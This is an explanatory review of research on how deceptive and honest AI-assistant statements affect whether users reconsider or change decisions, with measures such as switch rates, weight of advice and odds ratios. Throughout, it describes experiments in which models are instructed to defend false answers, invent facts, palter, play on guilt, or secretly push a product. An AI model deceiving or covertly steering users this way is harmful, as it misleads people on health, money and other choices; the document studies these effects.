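# How Deceptive and Honest Statements from AI Assistants Affect Whether Users Revisit Their Decisions

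## What it means to revisit a decision, and what counts as deception

AI assistants such as ChatGPT converse in ordinary language using large language models, which are systems trained on huge amounts of text. People consult them about health, money and work, often after making up their minds. The answers may be true or false, and a false answer may come from a mistake or from an instruction to mislead. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether these answers lead people to leave a decision alone, look at it again or change it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite a 2025 estimate that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week and send most of their messages to get information or practical guidance.

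### From a choice to a changed choice

A woman compares two health plans and chooses the one with a low monthly premium and a high deductible, the amount she must pay herself before the insurer starts paying. This is her first decision. She mentions it to an AI assistant, which replies that the plan doesn't cover her regular medicine. She can then keep her choice without reconsidering it, or she can check the plan documents and weigh the choice again. If she weighs it again, she may keep the same plan or switch to a different one.

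There are four steps: the user makes a first decision, the assistant makes a statement, the user reopens the decision or doesn't, and the user revises it or doesn't. Reopening (or revisiting) a decision means considering it again, whether or not it changes, and revising it means changing it.

Correcting a decision means replacing it with a better one, and someone has to know which choice was better. Each of these steps can happen without the next. Jones and colleagues had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an assistant that argued for an answer the experimenters had assigned to it. One participant kept a wrong answer after hearing a correct explanation (reopening without revision), and another gave up a right answer (revision without correction). In their first experiment, 79% of participants took the assistant's side on the last question, yet accuracy on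 that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. The experimenters had given the assistant the right answer only about half the time, which held accuracy down. Still, counting changed answers is a poor way to tell whether people ended up better off.

Reopening is also the hardest step to observe. The woman might switch plans on the assistant's word without looking at a single document. By choosing again, she has reconsidered the matter in a minimal sense, but a record of her two answers would look the same if she had spent an evening reading the documents.

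### Deception, error, misleading truth and hidden goals

Four kinds of statement about her plan could move her, and they differ in truth and in aim.

| Kind | The assistant's statement | Truth and aim |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive falsehood | "This plan does not cover your medicine", under an instruction to steer her to a rival plan | False; the aim is a false belief |
| Honest error | The same sentence, from an outdated list of medicines | False; no aim to mislead |
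| Misleading truth | "Most members never reach the deductible", when her own treatment will carry her past it by March | True; the aim is a false belief |
| Hidden goal | Accurate facts about both plans, under an undisclosed instruction to sell one | True; the aim is a sale she does not know about |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definitions. To lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A statement can therefore be a lie even if nobody believes it, but it deceives only if it causes a false belief.

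Experimenters need to define a deceptive statement as one that a person makes, or a program produces under instruction, to cause a false belief, whether or not it succeeds. The statement may be false, or true but misleading. If a statement counted as deceptive only when it worked, participants who saw through it would drop out of the count, and deception would appear to work every time by definition.

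Philosophical definitions of deception presuppose a speaker with beliefs and intentions, so they fit a language model awkwardly. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use a definition from Park and colleagues that requires less of the speaker. It defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for language models, compares a model's statements with what the model otherwise represents as true. This separates honesty from accuracy, which concerns whether the model's beliefs match the facts. Experiments with human participants mostly avoid the problem of attributing an aim to the model, because the researchers specify the aim in their instructions. Jones and colleagues, for example, told their model to argue for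 the assigned answer as effectively as it could and explicitly permitted it to produce false information.

An honest error lacks that aim. Some philosophers accept that a person can deceive by mistake, but many keep "deceive" for intentional cases and say "mislead" for the rest. Users may not be able to tell an honest error from deception. Jones and colleagues asked participants afterwards why the advisor had been wrong. For the assistant that had argued for the wrong answer on all four earlier questions, participants gave accidental error an average rating of 5.7 out of 7 and a deliberate instruction to mislead, which was the true explanation, 5.9. If people cannot tell the two apart, we can probably learn something about honest mistakes from experiments with deceptive statements. But Jones and colleagues point out that a system may argue more persuasively when its errors are inadvertent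 than when it is told to defend a falsehood.

In research on negotiation, *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a mistaken impression. In the paper's example, a recruiter with only one suitable candidate tells her, accurately, that more than a hundred people applied. Paltering differs from staying silent because the speaker creates the false impression rather than leaving one uncorrected. Of 65 executives in a pilot study, 80% considered their own paltering honest, while people on the receiving end judged it as bad as lying.

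Jones and colleagues classified 3,563 conversations and found only 51 in which the persuader paltered, using misleading statements but no false ones. That count is uncertain because human coders agreed less about this category than about any other, but experiments of this sort very largely test plain falsehood.

Hidden goals are the hardest case to classify. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gave a model a covert aim in one condition but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. It is unclear whether concealing the aim is itself deception. A shopper who doesn't know that an assistant is there to sell her something lacks a true belief, and she may well hold the false belief that it is neutral. Philosophers disagree over whether deception must create false beliefs or can also consist in keeping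 people from true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists this as an open question. It seems safer to treat hidden goals as a separate category, since an assistant with something to sell can still give accurate facts that serve the buyer well.

Some writers would count much more as deception. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, borrow the term "banal deception" for misleading effects that come with a chatbot's ordinary friendliness and ease of use, and in which users themselves take part. This broader definition captures a real worry about chatbots, but it is less useful for designing an experiment. An experiment needs a comparison condition without deception, and hardly any conversation with a chatbot would count as free of deception under this definition.

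### Deception as a kind of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues adopt three nested categories from El-Sayed and colleagues. Persuasion is the broadest and covers any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that works by deliberately causing false beliefs. Persuasion that isn't manipulation is called rational persuasion, and it relies on facts and sound reasons.

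Manipulation does not require a false belief. An assistant could push the woman into the more expensive plan by making her feel guilty about her children's health, without telling her anything untrue. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because one speaker often does both. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame the client in the same session.

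The nested categories are least clear for a truthful assistant with a hidden goal. El-Sayed and colleagues define rationally persuasive output by its content (relevant facts, sound reasons, trustworthy evidence), so a sales assistant that hides its goal but gives accurate information could meet their standard. The same assistant would not meet the standard of Akbulut and colleagues, who add that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. A finding that such an assistant changes people's choices is therefore evidence about undisclosed influence, and calling it evidence about deception requires a further argument.

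Akbulut and colleagues also separate two harms. Process harm is the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change against her interest. In the health-plan case, the process harm occurs when the assistant makes the statement, and the outcome harm depends on what she does next.

### Two directions of effect

A false statement can lead a person to abandon a sound decision. If the woman's plan covers her medicine but the assistant says it doesn't, the assistant has made a false challenge. The challenge succeeds if she switches plans.

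Deception can also keep a user from revisiting a poor decision. Suppose the plan doesn't cover her medicine, but the assistant falsely reassures her that it covers everything she needs. If she believes this, she keeps the plan and finds out at the pharmacy. Because she never reconsidered or changed her decision, a researcher who counts switches would record no effect.

Akbulut and colleagues built part of this distinction into their measures. Participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those who started on the side opposite the model's goal could "flip" by crossing the midpoint. Those who started on the model's side, or exactly at 50, could only strengthen their belief, for example by moving from 60 to 90. Researchers can use the strengthening measure to detect reassurance, but not to tell whether the original belief deserved strengthening or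 whether the person reexamined the choice carefully or at all.

Other studies leave out reassurance on purpose. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed participants a model's advice only when it contradicted their first answer, because in a preliminary test with ten students, nobody had changed a decision after advice that agreed with it. This design is sensible for counting changed decisions, but it can't show how false reassurance affects people's willingness to revisit a decision. There is some reason to expect an effect, since *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking in health questions, cites earlier research in which people grew more confident in their final decision after receiving advice, whether or not they took it.

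Honest statements can also encourage or discourage revisiting a decision. A true challenge can help the woman avoid a bad plan, and true reassurance can keep her from wasting an evening. A low rate of revision can be good or bad, depending on what people first chose.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design, the judge-advisor system. In these terms, taken from organisational psychology, the "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" offers information or suggestions. Recent work such as *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) credits the design to Sniezek and Van Swol's 2001 work, in which the advisors were other people.

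A trial has three stages. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again. The researcher compares the two answers and can use one of several formulas to turn the difference into a measure of reliance.

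A person's second answer may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to advice, such as a slip or a change of mood. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) used a dot-counting task and included some trials in which a silent silhouette replaced the advisor. These trials were meant to make participants take their first confidence rating seriously, but such trials also show how people answer the second time without advice.

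Research with human advisors has found that an advisor needs many good suggestions to build a good reputation but only a couple of bad ones to lose it. Even so, people find it hard to ignore bad advice completely. In studies of numerical estimates that *Right, No Matter Why* summarises, advice shifted the final figure by almost 50% when people considered it perfect, by about 30% when they considered it average, and by about 10% when they considered it bad. Jones and colleagues note that this older work mostly used numbers or binary choices as advice, which is very different from the advice of an assistant that argues its case over several messages.

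The most important feature of the design here is that every participant has to give a second answer. In the health-plan case, this would be like handing the woman a new enrolment form and waiting while she fills it in. Because the experimenter reopens the decision for participants, the study can measure only whether they revise it.

Some researchers have begun to distinguish how people use advice from whether they seek it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants played city managers who made forecasts. In one block of rounds, advice appeared automatically, so changes in the forecast reflected reliance on advice already on the screen. In another block, participants had to enter a code within a time limit to get the advice, so they could choose not to see it. Seeking advice is still not the same as reopening a settled decision, because participants had been told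 they would make a final forecast anyway.

### Scrutiny of the claim, or trust in the source

One explanation for why people change their answers when an assistant disagrees is that they scrutinise its claims. They follow the argument, compare it with what they know and look for contradictions. Jones and colleagues draw on the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo, who described how people sometimes think a message through in depth, which they called elaboration. If people change their answers because of this scrutiny, true claims should persuade them more often than false ones, because false positions are harder to defend without making a mistake.

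On the other account, people use the source of a claim as a shortcut for judging it. Decades of research on human communication show that a message is more persuasive when its source seems expert, likeable and trustworthy. A track record can have the same effect. Someone who has seen an advisor be right four times may accept the fifth answer without examining it. If this account is right, a false statement from a trusted assistant should be about as persuasive as a true one. It is uncertain how much people trust machines to begin with, since earlier studies found that people trusted computers too little in some circumstances and too much in others.

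The accounts can make opposite predictions about how people respond to an assistant with a bad record. People might become wary and examine each claim, so that whether it is true has more effect on their decisions. Or they might learn that the assistant is always wrong and pick the other answer, which also takes no scrutiny. They couldn't use that rule with an assistant that is right half the time, so they would have to think for themselves. Jones and colleagues tested both predictions. They also compared full conversations with hints, each a single line naming the supposed correct answer. A hint contains no argument to examine, so any influence it has must come from its source or from how plausible the answer looks.

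Scrutiny and trust also lead to different expectations about whether users reopen a decision. If the woman scrutinises the false claim that her plan leaves out her medicine, it prompts her to check the plan documents, and she finds the medicine listed and keeps her plan. If she trusts the source, she does not check the documents. She may then switch plans because of a false challenge, or keep a bad plan because of false reassurance, without seriously reconsidering the decision in either case.

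## How researchers measure reconsideration, reliance and decision change

Researchers can't observe reconsideration directly, so they infer it from people's initial and final answers, the time between the two, the messages people typed and their ratings of their own thinking. Most published measures use only the two answers, so they measure revision rather than reconsideration itself.

### Counting switches

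The simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of people who abandon their first answer for the one the assistant argues for.

switch rate = people who switch to the assistant's answer ÷ people whose first answer the assistant contradicted

If an assistant contradicts 50 people and 20 of them adopt its answer, the switch rate is 40%. This version of the formula divides by the number of contradicted answers, but another divides by the number of all answers. If the assistant had also agreed with 50 other people, the second version would give 20%. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) gives both versions. It reviews the existing measures, then applies its own to the decisions of 330 clinicians. Some researchers also use "switch rate" for any change of answer after advice, even a change to something the assistant didn't recommend.

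Campagner and colleagues' main objection is that a switch rate lumps together changes for the better and changes for the worse. This matters when assistants may deceive, as an invented example shows. Suppose two groups of 200 users answer a yes-or-no question, and 100 in each group get it right. An honest assistant then argues for the right answer in the first group, and 60 of the users who were wrong switch. A deceptive assistant argues for the wrong answer in the second group, and 60 of the users who were right switch. Nobody changes an answer that the assistant agrees with. The switch rate is the same in both groups, but the number of correct answers rises to 160 in the first and falls to 40 in the second.

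| | Honest assistant | Deceptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users right at first | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Users whom the assistant contradicts | the 100 who are wrong | the 100 who are right |
| Contradicted users who switch | 60 | 60 |
| Switch rate | 60% | 60% |
| Users right at the end | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) |
| Contradicted users who reopen the question | 90 | 60 |
| Contradicted users who reopen it and keep their answer | 30 | 0 |

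The switch rates match, yet accuracy rises from 50% to 80% in one group and falls to 20% in the other. A researcher who knows the correct answers can calculate this easily. The last two rows are harder to fill in because people's first and final answers don't show whether they reconsidered. The honest assistant led 90 people to reconsider, of whom 30 kept their first answer and 60 switched. The deceptive assistant led only 60 people to reconsider, and all of them switched. The switch rates are therefore equal even though the honest assistant prompted more people to reconsider and the deceptive one persuaded a larger share of those who did.

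Some people would change their answer without hearing any argument, because they were guessing the first time. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a chance baseline. If a person holds the first of two possible answers with confidence c, where 0 means completely unsure and 1 means certain, the baseline is:

chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

One way to understand the formula is to imagine that the person sticks to their answer a fraction c of the time and guesses the rest of the time, with half of the guesses landing on the other option. By chance alone, someone who is certain (c = 1) never switches, someone who is completely unsure (c = 0) switches half the time, and someone with a confidence of 0.6 switches 20% of the time.

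The baseline matters in their first experiment. For the last conversation, the experimenters picked the questions participants felt least sure about. Confidence averaged 21%, so the baseline averaged 40%, and the assistant's 79% success rate was about 39 percentage points above chance. For the earlier conversations, they picked questions that participants had answered with 91% confidence on average, for which the formula gives a baseline below 5%.

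The formula assumes that a confidence rating translates directly into a chance of guessing. A group that answered twice without advice would have tested this assumption, but the experiment had none. People who remember their first answer may repeat it even if they were unsure of it. If so, the baseline is too high and the comparison underestimates the assistant's effect.

### Measuring how far a belief moves

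A switch is all or nothing, but people can also become more or less sure of something without changing sides. The flip and strengthening measures that Akbulut and colleagues use on their 0–100 scale cover both cases. As formulas, they are:

flip rate = people who cross 50 to the assistant's side ÷ people who started on the opposite side

strengthening rate = people who move further towards the assistant's end ÷ people who started on its side or exactly at 50

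Suppose the assistant argues for the position above 50. If four of ten people who start below 50 finish above it, the flip rate is 40%. If six of ten people who start at 50 or higher finish higher than they began, the strengthening rate is 60%.

A person counts as having flipped only if their belief crosses the midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 counts and a move from 5 to 45 does not, even though the second is twenty times as large. Under the strengthening rate, someone who starts on the assistant's side at 60 and drops to 30 after talking to it has switched sides, but is counted only as a person whose belief did not strengthen. A person who starts at 100 cannot move any higher, so they can never count as strengthened.

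Jones and colleagues measure how far a person's view shifts toward or away from the assistant's answer. They combine the person's answer and confidence into one number, from −100 (complete confidence in the opposite answer) to +100 (complete confidence in the assistant's answer).

confidence change = (second rating − first rating) / 2

Confidence change is half the difference between a participant's initial and final ratings, which are negative when she favors her own answer and positive when she favors the assistant's. Halving the difference keeps it between −100 and +100, which makes it easier to compare with other studies. A participant who starts out 40% sure of her own answer (−40) and ends up 80% sure of the assistant's (+80) has a confidence change of 60 points. The measure captures shifts in confidence that a switch rate would miss, but it doesn't show who switched. For example, a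 participant who goes from −90 to −30 keeps her answer, yet she has the same confidence change of 30 points as one who goes from −20 to +40 and abandons his.

Other researchers use almost the same name for a different measure. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked participants before and after advice how confident they felt in their current decision, then added up the differences over 16 tasks. A participant who went from moderately confident in one answer to equally confident in the other would add nothing to this total, but would show a large shift towards the assistant on Jones and colleagues' scale.

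For numerical estimates, the standard measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advised value, divided by the distance between the two.

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the woman choosing a health plan estimates that she will need 40 appointments next year. The assistant says 80, and she changes her estimate to 60. Her weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

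A weight of 0.5 can reflect an improvement or a mistake. If the true number is 80, her error shrinks from 40 to 20, but if it is 45, her error grows from 5 to 15. The formula also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 78 and advice of 80, a final answer of 84 gives a weight of 3. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so it can't measure the effect of reassurance.

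Campagner and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, which drop the minus signs, so the score no longer shows whether someone moved towards the advice or away from it. If the woman distrusts the assistant so much that she lowers her estimate from 40 to 20, the signed formula gives −0.5, but theirs gives +0.5, the same score as if she had moved halfway towards the advice. For yes-or-no decisions, the measure gives no more information than the switch rate, because a person whom the assistant contradicts can only score 0 or 1.

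### Following advice and following it appropriately

Researchers measure reliance by whether people act on advice, which is different from whether they trust the adviser. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that taking the advice is still the best option. Questionnaires about trust are therefore only a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, explaining about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

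The basic behavioural measure is the following rate, which researchers usually call the agreement fraction.

following rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers

The override rate is the share of final answers that go against the advice. In the 200-user example, 160 final answers match the advice in each group, so the following rate is 80% and the override rate is 20% for both assistants. However, 100 of those 160 users had already chosen the same answer before they received any advice, so the following rate includes agreement that the assistant didn't cause. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) uses "reliance" for both adhering to and overriding recommendations, and argues that researchers often confuse reliance with the quality of decisions. The invented groups show why that is a mistake, since they rely on their assistants equally but one ends up four times as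 accurate as the other.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues measure the two parts separately.

relative AI reliance = people who switch to the right answer ÷ people who were wrong at first and received right advice

relative self-reliance = people who keep the right answer ÷ people who were right at first and received wrong advice

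If 40 people whose initial answers are wrong receive correct advice and 12 of them switch to it, relative AI reliance is 30%. If 50 people whose initial answers are correct receive wrong advice and 36 of them keep their answers, relative self-reliance is 72%.

These invented figures are close to what Schemmer and colleagues found. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI system that classified half of the selected reviews correctly. When the system gave only its verdict, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. When it also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the figures were 38.87% and 69.45%.

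Participants switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they seem to have been stubborn about advice in general. Schemmer and colleagues conclude from the 71.87% rate of resisting wrong advice that participants could tell when advice was wrong, which seems too generous. With highlighted words, participants told right advice from wrong somewhat better, switching to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31%.

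The gap between those two switching rates is the truth advantage, meaning how much more often an assistant persuades people when it argues for a true claim than for a false one. It equals relative AI reliance plus relative self-reliance, minus 100%. For the hotel reviews, the published figures give a truth advantage of about 1.5 percentage points without highlighting and 8.3 with it. This is a rough estimate because it compares questions people first got wrong with questions they first got right, and they may have felt surer about one kind than the other.

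Researchers need to report both how often people switch to right advice (relative AI reliance) and how often they resist wrong advice, because a change that improves one can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to right advice than explanations that only listed features. But people who saw examples were also worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Researchers who reported only relative AI reliance would have favored the examples.

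A single overall score can also mislead. If a system is right most of the time, people's scores will rise when they follow its advice more often, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against treating the result as evidence of better discernment.

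Experiments that assign each participant to an always-honest or always-deceptive assistant must combine the two groups to get both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The honest assistant in the 200-user example never gives wrong advice, so researchers can measure relative AI reliance (60%) but not relative self-reliance. For the deceptive assistant, they can measure only relative self-reliance (40%). The truth advantage here is 60% plus 40% minus 100%, or zero.

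Schemmer and colleagues also exclude every case in which the advice agrees with the first answer, because when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on herself. This is sensible, but it means the measure leaves out false reassurance. Other researchers keep those cases. Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach, used in about ten of the 22 studies, which counts a wrong answer as over-reliance if it follows wrong advice, even when the person was wrong from the start. Campagner and colleagues put cases where the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong in a separate category called "detrimental reliance". Both labels assume that the advice contributed to the outcome, but a user who would have stayed wrong anyway produces the same data as one who was about to check the policy documents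 and stopped because the assistant had reassured her.

The pair of measures also requires a correct answer, and many questions that people bring to assistants don't have one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice. A researcher can count how many people change their minds about leaving a job, but can't classify those changes as appropriate or inappropriate without first deciding what each person ought to do.

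Some researchers dispute the usual definition of appropriate reliance, even where there is a correct answer. Epistemic Decisions Lab (2024) reanalyzed one dataset and reported that following the AI too often or too rarely accounted for only a small part of the performance that human-AI teams lost. A low score on decision quality therefore isn't by itself a sign that people followed the system too much or too little.

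### Signs of reflection

Researchers need evidence beyond the two answers to learn what happened between them. Six kinds are available, and they differ in whether they show thought or only activity.

| Measure | What researchers can record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Minutes between the assistant's statement and the next answer | Activity. A very short time suggests little thought, but a long time may mean slow reading or distraction |
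| Follow-up questions | Number and content of the user's messages | Activity if counted; thought if the questions test the claim |
| Source checks | Searches made and documents opened | Activity, usually with some doubt behind it. What the person does with the source shows thought |
| Unprompted reopening | Returns to an earlier answer that nobody requested | Revisiting itself, though not how careful it was |
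| Written reasons | The user's explanation of the final answer | Thought, if the reasons go beyond what the assistant supplied |
| Self-report scales | Ratings such as "How much did you think deeply?" | The person's impression of her own thinking |

The number of messages a user sends can be a poor measure of how carefully they scrutinise an assistant's claim. A woman asking about her health plan might send six messages, several of them only "really?" or "are you sure?", and learn nothing. A single message asking which page of the policy lists the excluded medicines would be good evidence that she is scrutinising the claim, but she would score as less reflective on a message count.

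Time spent and message counts are often poor outcome measures because they partly reflect the experiment's instructions. *Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023) required at least five minutes of participation and, for those who talked to a chatbot, at least ten messages. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the model. Jones and colleagues set an upper limit of five minutes, and conversations in their first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average.

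Some experiments prevent participants from checking sources. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use Google or textbooks and excluded the few who admitted consulting outside sources. In their public policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues didn't allow participants to leave the browser window, because a quick search would have revealed that the charities in the experiment were invented. These restrictions are reasonable, but checking a source is probably the most useful thing a person can do after hearing a doubtful claim. When researchers forbid it, they can't measure whether deceptive statements make people less likely to do it.

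Written reasons give more insight into participants' thinking. Jones and colleagues asked participants for a reason with each updated answer. Repeating the assistant's argument shows that a participant has at least read it, and adding a counterexample shows that they have worked on the problem. But people can make up a justification after choosing an answer for some other reason, and having to write one may make them think harder than they otherwise would.

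Park and colleagues compared independent ratings of people's reasoning with people's own ratings. They asked 80 people to decide whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more for their next five years. One group wrote in an empty text box. The other three groups each talked to a different chatbot, which asked questions, gave advice or did both. Two raters, who didn't know which group each text came from, counted the reasons and decision strategies in it. The group whose chatbot did both produced significantly more reasons and strategies than the other groups. But when participants rated the depth of their own thinking, the groups did not differ significantly.

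Park and colleagues explain the mismatch by citing earlier research in which people's self-assessments correlated only weakly with outside standards, at 0.29 on average. This explanation is plausible, and it is a strong argument against relying on self-report alone. The raters' count is also imperfect, because a person with one decisive reason scores lower than a person with four weak ones, and a chatbot that supplies ideas gives its users more to mention. The researchers also used software to count words by category and found more words about leisure and home life in the combined condition. This result shows which topics people covered but is weaker evidence of how well they thought.

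In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured general thinking style with a cognitive reflection test, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers to measure how readily people resist their first response. Researchers can use the test to study whether reflective people are harder to deceive, but a high score doesn't show that someone reflected on any particular claim.

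Requests for further advice can also be mistaken for reflection. In their finance studies, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to talk to a professional adviser. Participants had already locked in their investment strategy, and the adviser would have helped them apply it to their own money, so the researchers reasonably classify a "yes" as commitment to the choice. In the health studies, participants were offered a consultation with an adviser about the supplement they had chosen, and a "yes" could mean either commitment or doubt.

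### When everyone has to answer twice

The best measure of whether people revisit decisions is whether they do so unprompted, but standard experiments cannot capture this because they ask participants for a second answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the judge-advisor sequence, in which participants answer, receive advice and answer again. Danry and colleagues, for example, had participants rate how true each statement was, showed them the AI system's verdict and asked every time whether they would like to revise their rating.

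The difficulty is easiest to see if we split the switch rate into two parts.

share who switch = share who reopen × share of reopeners who switch

In the 200-user example, 90% of the honest assistant's users reopen their decision, and 67% of those change it. With the deceptive assistant, 60% reopen their decision, and all of them change it. About 60% of users in each group therefore change their decision. If the experimenter instead asks everyone for a second answer, all users in both groups reopen their decision, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant's honesty affects reopening.

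Requiring everyone to answer again can also distort the switch rate. Ten people in the honest group and 40 in the deceptive group would otherwise have left their answers alone, and some of them may switch just because they are asked again. The honest assistant's total could then be anywhere from 60 to 70 switches, and the deceptive assistant's anywhere from 60 to 100. An experiment might therefore find the deceptive assistant much more persuasive, even though both assistants would change the same number of decisions if people were free not to answer again.

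False reassurance, by contrast, does not show up as a changed answer. The deceptive assistant in the example also tells 100 people that their wrong answer is right, and they repeat it when the experimenter asks again.

Danry and colleagues' interface adds a smaller ambiguity because the slider for the second rating started at the participant's previous rating. It would stay there whether a person considered the explanation and rejected it or simply skipped to the next statement. The wording may also have an effect, since asking people whether they would like to revise an answer could suggest that something is wrong with it.

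Collecting two answers is useful because, as Schemmer and colleagues argue, without a first answer nobody can know what the person would have decided alone. Four of the 22 studies showed the advice from the start in at least one experiment, which gives no way to count switches. If the second answer were optional, researchers would learn the final views only of people who chose to reopen the question. An experimenter could instead let participants move on to another task, with a button for going back, and ask everyone for a final answer at the end. The experimenter could then measure reopening by use of the button and revision by the final answer.

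### Percentage points and odds ratios

Studies also differ in how they express the size of an effect. A percentage-point change is one share minus another. If 50% of people switch in one condition and 60% in another, the difference is 10 percentage points.

An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one condition by the odds in another. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 60% of people change their decision in the first condition and 50% do in the second, the odds are 1.5 (60 to 40) and 1 (50 to 50), so the odds ratio is 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means the outcome is less common in the first condition.

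The same percentage-point change can give very different odds ratios. A rise from 50% to 60% gives an odds ratio of 1.5, while a rise from 5% to 15% gives about 3.4. The same odds ratio can also reflect a large or small change in the share of people affected. An odds ratio of 2 raises a share of 50% to 67%, but a share of 2% only to about 4%. It doesn't mean exactly "twice as likely" in either case, and going from 50% to 67% makes the outcome only a third more likely.

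*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports one result as both percentages and an odds ratio. When the AI advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference of 2.3 percentage points and an odds ratio of 0.91. The override rate was about 6% lower with explanations, though the odds ratio could be misread as a 9% reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.69 to 1.20, so the data are compatible with a moderate decrease, no change or a small increase.

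Campagner and colleagues propose comparing accuracy with and without AI support using an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct decision with support by the odds without it. In the 200-user example, the odds of a correct decision start at 1. With the honest assistant they rise to 160 to 40, a ratio of 4, and with the deceptive assistant they fall to 40 to 160, a ratio of 0.25. Accuracy rises by 30 percentage points in the first case and falls by 30 in the second. The two ratios represent equally strong effects in opposite directions, although 0.25 looks much smaller than 4.

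The meaning of an odds ratio also depends on the comparison. Jones and colleagues test switching against the chance baseline and report their coefficients as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a coefficient of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.7. Akbulut and colleagues compare people who talked to a model with people who read information cards that also favoured one option. An odds ratio of 1 in their study therefore means that the model was no more effective than the cards, which may themselves have changed some minds. They publish the underlying counts in an appendix, so readers can calculate the percentage-point differences.

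## How experiments build deceptive and honest conditions

An experiment measures the effect of deception by comparing a deceptive condition with an honest one, so the result depends as much on the honest condition as on the deceptive one. Researchers have built these pairs in at least four ways. The table applies each to the woman with the health plan, whom an assistant now tries to get to switch to a rival plan.

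| What differs | Deceptive condition | Honest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the conclusion | The assistant argues that her plan excludes her medicine, but the plan covers it | The assistant argues the same thing under the same instructions, and the plan does exclude it |
| Permission to mislead | The assistant promotes the rival plan and may invent facts | The assistant promotes the rival plan with accurate facts only |
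| Manipulation added to a hidden goal | The assistant secretly promotes the rival plan and plays on her guilt and fear | The assistant secretly promotes the rival plan under an instruction not to deceive her |
| Hidden goal | The assistant secretly promotes the rival plan | The assistant helps her find the plan that suits her |

### What each contrast can prove

Jones and colleagues varied whether the persuader defended a true or a false answer. They gave their model the same instructions either way, including permission to make false statements. If people switch to true answers more often than to false ones, true answers are probably easier to defend or harder to resist. This wouldn't show that an honest assistant persuades better than a dishonest one, because the model was just as free to lie when it defended the truth. A language model may also argue better for the true answer because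 it would usually give that answer to a neutral question. The researchers could partly separate truth from belief with human persuaders, who had to argue against their own first answer in 48% of trials.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so arguing for one nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. The conditions also differed in whether the model supported or challenged participants' existing views, because participants had picked theories they found partly credible.

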